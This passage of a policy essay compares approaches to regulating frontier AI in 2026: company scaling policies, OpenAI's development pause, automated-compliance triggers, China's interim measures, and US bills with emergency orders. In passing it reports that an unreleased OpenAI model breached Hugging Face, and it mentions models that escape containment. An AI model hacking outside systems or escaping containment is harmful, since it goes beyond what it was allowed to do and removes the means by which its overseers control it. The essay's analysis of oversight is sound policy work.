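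| One public agency paid for much of the work and could change its conditions | No. Private money pays for most of it |
| Cheap experiments could test the hazard | For some hazards, such as hacking in an isolated network |
| The organism stayed the same while scientists studied it | No. Developers release new models every few months |

The last and perhaps most important difference is that every experiment on the standard strain of *E. coli* added to what scientists knew about it, while a study of one AI model may not apply to the next. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work. It reports that the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish (Anthropic, 2026).

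The lack of public funding is easier to work around. A government could attach safety conditions to its AI contracts, much as the NIH did with its grants. But a developer could turn down the contract and keep its other customers, while few university biologists in 1976 could have managed without NIH grants.

### If-then commitments

The scientists at Asilomar matched precautions to their best guess about each experiment's risk. An if-then commitment instead bases them on a test of what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a particular dangerous capability, the developer must delay release or further development until specific protections are in place.

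In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do this should not even keep the model.

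The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that test safely. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Novices could try similar laboratory tasks with a harmless germ. Researchers could have a human expert play the AI in a chat, note where the advice helped most, and turn those moments into quick questions for real models. The cheapest substitute is a set of biology questions, which is mainly useful for ruling danger out, because a model that answers badly probably cannot replace an expert adviser. A model that answers well may still be unable to guide a novice through the work.

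People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on an if-then rule, because it requires protections only when a dangerous capability appears and imposes little more than the cost of testing until then. Xavier would combine such rules with a fixed review every three or six months, so that officials also look for dangers nobody wrote a rule for. The combination is sensible, although Xavier has not tested it.

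### When companies reached their own thresholds

Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and its experience shows that triggers work poorly when test results are ambiguous. By early 2026, its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the ambiguous result persuaded few of them.

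In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy under Karnofsky's leadership. The earlier version had implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic dropped this commitment and turned some of its planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

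Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. A footnote also let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund were at first unhappy about the change in policy but decided that honesty about the limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, is more critical and treats the change as a question of broken trust. Both views support having somebody other than the developer decide when a model has reached a threshold.

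Companies can revise their safety policies quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was out by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. The company now also sets itself public but non-binding safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page keeps the old wording of goals the company has completed or substantially changed, so outsiders can see what it altered. A regulator could require the same of every developer at almost no cost.

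OpenAI's record is more encouraging in one respect, because its trigger coincided with a real slowdown in development. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at the "Critical" level. On August 7, 2026, the company decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and extended its monitoring. It confirmed Astra's level on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

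The trigger only partly explains OpenAI's response, because the company was also reacting to its models' hack of Hugging Face. That hack also shows a gap in the thresholds. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, which requires safeguards during development, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a different, unreleased model carried out the breach. The harm therefore came from a model that OpenAI had not placed at that level.

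OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework, which Axios said dated mostly from 2023. There were good reasons to update it, but outsiders find it hard to trust a company that rewrites a safety rule just as its model reaches the rule's limit. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, had already criticized an earlier revision for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025).

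LawAI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?* explains that California's SB 53 makes a large developer follow its own safety framework, but only until the developer updates it. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It can still change what triggers its own obligations. A stricter law could apply changes that weaken a commitment only to models the developer has not yet begun to train.

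### Duties that begin when compliance is cheap

A trigger can also depend on the cost of obeying a rule. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, predicts that AI systems will increasingly do compliance work such as testing models, watching for incidents and filing reports. It therefore proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature could pass a rule now but delay its start until AI can do most of this work cheaply.

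Its sample law, in which all the numbers are placeholders, would fine anyone who exported certain model weights without permission. The law would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that either made a novice 50 per cent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halved the cost of doing so. The permission requirement would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless models, miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per test.

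The proposal would help small companies most, since large ones can already afford human experts. Software companies would also learn from it that a market for compliance tools was coming. But such tools would never make some duties cheap, such as guarding a data centre or waiting six months before release.

When dangerous models are rare, a tool with error rates of 1 per cent can flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. If it checked 1,000 models and five were dangerous, it would flag about ten harmless models along with the five dangerous ones. Companies would still need experts to identify which of the flagged models were dangerous.

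Showing that the tool was good enough would also be hard. By the rule of three, it would have to identify about 300 dangerous models without a miss before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1 per cent, and nobody has 300 such models. Unless the Secretary accepted weaker evidence, the rule might not take effect until long after dangerous models were common.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* acknowledges that the rule could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools to check for them. The trigger therefore suits paperwork requirements better than rules meant to prevent catastrophe. A legislature could reduce the risk by adding a latest start date, as the European Commission did in its proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules until technical standards are available.

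### China's interim measures

China relies more on its regulators' continuing discretion to change rules. Its ministries often issue rules as "interim measures", which have full legal force but are expected to change. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures for generative AI in July 2023, three months after publishing a stricter draft. The draft would have required providers to ensure that their training data was accurate. The final version required them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy, and exempted systems that were not available to the public.

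The agencies left the technical detail to documents that are easier to change. In February 2024, a standards committee published requirements for testing models, including a bank of at least 2,000 questions and a pass rate of 90 per cent on a sample of them. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. China could set a pass level so early because much of the test concerns content that the government has banned, so officials can decide what counts as a bad answer. They can't decide in the same way how much a model helps someone build a weapon, because that is a question of fact.

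Calling a rule "interim" does not guarantee that it will be revised. China's interim regulations on value-added tax took effect in 1994, and the law that replaced them took effect only in 2026. Interim measures often have no expiry date, and companies have limited means of forcing an agency to reconsider them. The government controls when a rule changes, and can tighten it as quickly as relax it.

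China is now moving towards more permanent rules. Its cabinet included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. On November 3, 2026, the national economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng's report *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. If legislators follow the earlier pattern, the law will set broad duties and the agencies will keep control of the details.

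### What revision costs

A rule that may change is more expensive to follow. A $30 million testing system that lasts six years costs a company $5 million a year, but if a rule change makes it useless after two years, it costs $15 million a year. Some companies will delay the investment, which also delays the protection. A regulator can reduce this cost by announcing changes well ahead, but then it cannot respond quickly to a new danger.

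Each review also gives lobbyists another opportunity to weaken the rule. If an industry has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each review, it has a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four reviews. Campaigners for stricter rules get the same number of opportunities, though, and the particle limits mostly became stricter. Those campaigners had decades of health studies to rely on, which AI campaigners do not have.

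American procedure makes revision slow. To change most binding rules, a federal agency must publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final decision. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office found that the 16 major rules it examined had taken about four years on average. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall about 1,300-fold in that time. Relaxing a rule takes the same procedure, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that an agency must give good reasons for repealing a safety rule, just as for issuing one.

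Agencies and legislatures can sometimes avoid the delay. An agency with a good reason for urgency can issue an "interim final rule" that applies immediately and take comments afterwards. Conditions on grants and contracts are exempt from the normal procedure, which is part of why the NIH could act flexibly on recombinant DNA. A statute can also put the triggering event in the rule itself, so the agency goes through the full procedure once and later only has to find that the event has occurred.

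Courts have become another obstacle to revising rules. From 1984, judges generally accepted a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, and the agency could later adopt a different reasonable reading. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan gave a future AI law as an example of a statute Congress would have to write without foreseeing every question.

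The ruling is particularly awkward for adaptive rules. Suppose Congress regulated "highly capable" models without defining the term, and an agency first applied it to models above a compute threshold. If the agency later wanted to cover smaller models that had become just as dangerous, a court could decide that the statute did not allow it. The Supreme Court also said that an agency's reading is more persuasive if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it, so courts may give a revised reading less weight.

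Congress can avoid much of this problem by explicitly giving the agency the power. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can still leave a decision to an agency, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. An AI law could therefore authorise an agency to raise or lower a compute threshold or replace it with another measure, and the law could list the evidence the agency must consider. The ruling applies only to federal agencies, so California can decide how much freedom to give its own agencies.

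## How current frontier AI plans combine the steps

By December 2026, the United States had one voluntary accord with frontier developers and three serious bills to regulate them. None of these plans relies on disclosure, liability or standards alone. They differ in which step comes first and in how much the government must prepare before that step can work.

### Four American plans

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum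 internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditor therefore arrives a month before the standards it is supposed to check. It could use the month to learn how the company works, but the company will still write the standards and choose who checks them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had already argued that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select.

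The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would start by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements. As introduced, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to issue those requirements within 180 days of enactment. Developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors within a year of enactment, about six months after the requirements are due.

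The department would have the same 180 days to write rules for licensing independent verification organisations, which would assess the largest developers. Those developers would have to hire one within a year of the department first licensing an organisation with room for a client. Even if the department finished the rules on time and issued that licence the same day, the hiring deadline would fall at the end of June 2028. That schedule is optimistic, since major federal rules have taken about four years on average.

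Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills now before Congress. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The draft combines early emergency orders with government testing and liability, and leaves room for limits on the pace of AI development. Most of its duties would begin only after 18 months. Developers would have to write safety frameworks and report incidents, and states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety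 Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

| Plan | What comes first | What waits | What the later steps need from the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Safety teams, auditors and roadmaps by December 31, 2026 | Companies' own minimum standards, by January 31, 2027; audit results, with no date | Standards definite enough for an auditor to find a breach |
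| FRONTIER Act, July text | Emergency powers on enactment; federal rules within 180 days | Frameworks, after a year; assessments of adequacy, probably from 2028 | A federal minimum for the frameworks, and licensed assessors with a workable method |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Emergency orders | Most other duties, for 18 months | Government staff and test methods, built up during the wait |
| MONITOR Act | Approval of each advanced model | The model's release | Tests and a pass level before the first application arrives |

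MONITOR needs the most knowledge at the start. An agency without a good test would have to refuse every model or approve models on its officials' judgement. The agency would also need enough staff to keep up with submissions. If developers submitted three models a month and the agency could evaluate only two, 12 models would be waiting after a year, and the next applicant would wait six months.

A deadline for the agency solves that problem but can also make the evaluation optional. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another proposal, under which a federal centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the centre runs out of time. If the centre is understaffed, models could therefore be released before their evaluations are finished. As a backstop, the institute suggests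 liability for severe harm, with no general safe harbour.

A fifth plan may emerge from the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators were negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain models, subject to challenge in court. A duty of care is a principle, so Congress could pass it without agreeing on a test. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

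### Assessors who choose their own tests

The July text of the FRONTIER Act avoids writing tests into law too early by letting the verification organisations choose them. An organisation applying for a licence would submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, and a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary could license the organisation only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. The tests could therefore improve as fast as assessors developed new ones and officials approved them, without another vote in Congress.

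*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on the bill's June draft, sees the same advantage but compares the arrangement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's audits of financial controls. It warns that such assessments drift towards box-ticking without a minimum standard. The July text sets a minimum standard for frameworks. For the assessment itself, it sets only the general test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

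Few people could apply that test with confidence. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of disaster is below 0.5 per cent. An assessor who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent would pass the model, and one who puts it at 1 per cent would fail it. Both estimates could be reasonable, and the developer chooses the assessor.

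Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face this assessment. As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, other large developers would need only an audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

An adverse assessment would not by itself stop the developer from going ahead. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it had done or intended to do about any recommendations, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The July text does not directly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

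The text would also protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one missed hazard could bankrupt them. But the protection would leave the loss of their licence as the main penalty for careless work. Developers would get no immunity, so ordinary accident law would still apply to them.

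ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do the first assessments itself, because no independent private market yet exists, and hand the work over gradually if one develops. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry. Officials who have assessed a few models will also be better at deciding whom to license. This approach depends on Congress funding the team and on the government recruiting people whom the laboratories also want.

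### Emergency orders before there are standards

An emergency power lets a government act on a clear danger while still working out its general rules. The July text would give the Secretary of Commerce this power as soon as the bill became law. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making the findings again on current facts. A developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

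These limits work like a short sunset clause, but except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of business before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough.

The greater danger is that there is no agreed way to measure "imminent catastrophic risk." A Secretary could use the power to punish a company the president disliked, or spare one he favored. The July text requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, so a Secretary could avoid this requirement by never publishing any. Congress could remove the incentive not to publish by setting a date after which every final order must be based on published methods.

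Officials could still act arbitrarily if the law left out this power. According to ARI, the administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which together amounted to a licensing system that Congress had never enacted. Under the July text, any federal official, including the president, would have to use the bill's procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would benefit developers, although the procedure would also give the government a new power over them.

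An emergency order is useful only if the government hears about the danger and the company can obey. Under the July text, the emergency power would take effect immediately, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to open its channel for incident reports. Until then, the Secretary would depend on voluntary reports, journalists and intelligence agencies. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a separate bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems.

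Emergency orders can also help regulators write the missing standards. Each order under the July text would have to identify the practice that created the risk, state when it would end, and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary would publish final orders with sensitive details removed. If three orders required developers to isolate their test environments in the same way, officials would have a good basis for a general rule.

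### How far AI moves during the delay

Measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, offer one way to compare these timetables with the speed of AI progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

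If that pace continued, a delay of *m* months would multiply the time horizon by 2^(*m*/3.6). The time horizon would grow roughly threefold in the 180 days for the FRONTIER rules, tenfold in the year before frameworks are due, and 32-fold in the 18 months before most SAFE AI duties begin.

Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A threefold rise would bring that to about 84 hours, or two working weeks, and a 32-fold rise to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

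These figures do not mean that AI would be three or 32 times as dangerous. A longer time horizon on software tasks may be strong evidence of hacking ability but weak evidence of whether a model can help a novice with laboratory work. Danger also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how quickly defenders improve. A model that completes a task half the time may be useless to an attacker who gets only one attempt but good enough for one who can try a thousand times. Once a model can help with a particular attack, further progress may add little to the risk of that attack.

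The calculation is more useful for estimating how quickly a rule might go out of date. Public models could not pass a test built around 50-hour software tasks today, but at METR's rate they would complete half of those tasks in just over three months. A requirement to report incidents or store weights securely would go out of date much more slowly. A long delay is therefore a bigger problem for a law that names its tests in advance than for one that lets regulators or assessors choose them.

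The delay would also do less harm if incident reporting began in the first month, because testers would then have evidence to use during the 18 months.

### Starting with a warning

The White House has so far relied on what the legal scholar Tim Wu calls threats. In *Agency Threats* (2011), Wu defended officials who use warning letters, public statements and lists of best practices instead of binding rules. He argued that when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, a formal rule may lock in a mistake. A warning can still change what companies do, and officials can easily withdraw it. Wu thought such methods were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

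President Trump's AI task force fits this description closely. In October, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate corrective action. Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, held the same week. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

Nathan Cortez replied to Wu in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), using the history of medical software. In 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft policy on which computer products it would regulate as medical devices. It planned to leave alone many programs whose output a competent person could check before acting on it. The agency revised the draft in 1989, never finalized it, and withdrew it in 2005. By then, software had become far more complex and hospitals depended on it.

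The agency then kept relying heavily on informal guidance. By the time Cortez wrote, a cautious first position had shaped the field for more than 25 years, although nobody had decided to make it permanent. He argued that agencies facing a new technology should be less afraid of binding rules, and should use expiry dates and deadlines to limit the damage if a rule proved wrong.

Cortez's case shows that an informal policy can become as entrenched as a formal one. It does not show that a binding rule in 1987 would have been better, since officials would have written it before most doctors had a computer on their desks. Wu and Cortez both want early policy to be temporary, but they differ on whether an agency will replace an informal policy without being forced to. Cortez has the better argument for frontier AI, because Wu's approach ends when the industry settles down, and an industry whose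 models improve every month may not settle for a long time.

The accord could become entrenched in the same way. If six companies hire auditors and each decides what an audit covers, their choices may become the standard meaning of "audit" before Congress defines it. More than a dozen groups argued in a September letter to Senate leaders, posted by ARI (2026), that voluntary transparency would continue to fall short without binding federal standards.

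Setting a date for deciding what replaces the accord would reduce this risk. The task force gave itself 120 days from October 15, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. This deadline falls 12 days after the companies' last one, so officials will be able to see which companies kept their promises, though they may not yet have any audit findings.

### What a weak first step does to the next one

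Research on climate policy gives the best-developed account of how one law changes the politics of the next. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Jonas Meckling and colleagues, 2015) argued that governments often do better by supporting clean energy before putting a high price on carbon. Subsidies and purchase requirements create companies that make money from cleaner energy, and those companies lobby for stricter rules.

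California had a test of this in 2010, when oil companies funded a ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law. Clean-energy investors helped fund the campaign against the measure, which about 62 per cent of voters rejected. Many of those investors had more to defend because the state was already supporting renewable energy.

*Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018) describes how an early policy can remove the obstacles to a stronger one. It can lower compliance costs, create supporters, build the agencies that later rules will need and make it easier for other countries to join. For example, Germany guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity, which helped make solar panels cheaper worldwide.

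Early steps can also create opponents. German households paid for those guaranteed prices through their electricity bills, and by 2014 the surcharge was more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. It is also hard to tell how much of the later progress the early policies caused. Places where voters care about the climate are more likely to adopt both weak and strong policies, so a weak policy may seem to have led to a strong one when the voters' views led to both.

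For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent to the solar companies would be auditors, test designers and security firms, all of which would gain customers under the FRONTIER Act. Unlike solar companies, which compete with coal companies, AI auditors depend on developers for their income. They would gain from a law that required more audits but could lose clients by asking for tougher ones. So auditors are likely to be weaker allies for the next regulatory step than solar companies were, unless the government pays them or assigns them to developers.

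A weak law can keep a stronger one from passing if legislators treat the problem as solved. Congress took 40 years to rewrite the chemicals law it passed in 1976. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the bill "only the first step", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Whether further regulation follows depends partly on who is allowed to regulate.

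Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, affects who can take the next step. If a federal law is weak but lets states go further, any large state can act next. If it bars them, only Congress or a federal agency can. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes the July text of the FRONTIER Act for narrowing the earlier blanket preemption to three subjects. Under that text, states would still have been unable to impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

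ARI proposes a stricter order, in which states keep their full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong federal system. This would prevent a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. It would also give developers who want a single national rule a reason to help the federal system start on time.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) sets out the critics' case in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does, but evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

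The draft would also require the Commerce Department to go to court before blocking a model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

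The most serious objection for anyone concerned with the next step is that the draft ruled out most ways to strengthen it. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. The federal law would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and neither state legislatures nor courts could suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim argues that a law like this could end the unusually good opportunity for regulation that followed the summer's incidents.

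There is a reasonable case for the draft. The federal government had restricted Anthropic's own models a few months earlier without a statutory procedure, and involving a judge is a good way to protect companies from an official with a grudge. Letting evaluators choose their methods avoids fixing immature tests in law. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and credits it with ways to handle models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other concerns.

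Much of the disagreement over blocking models is about who should bear the harm from delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order blocking a model takes effect before the developer challenges it, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use while the government makes its case. Suppose wrongly suspending a harmless model costs $2 billion, and leaving a dangerous one in use until a judge rules costs $200 billion. Suspending models before the ruling is better if more than about one order in 100 is correct. If the dangerous model would do only $1 billion of harm in that time, more than two orders in three would have to be correct.

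For catastrophic risks, this calculation favours letting the government act first, with a quick hearing and a short time limit. But it leaves out the damage an administration could do by threatening orders it never issues, which no court would review. That is a good reason for strict procedures, but not for barring the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators. Companies can comment on a standard in advance and challenge a bad one in court, so standards are much less open to abuse than sudden orders.

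The opportunity was still open in December. Congress was considering three bills but had not passed any of them. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the bills would override stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.
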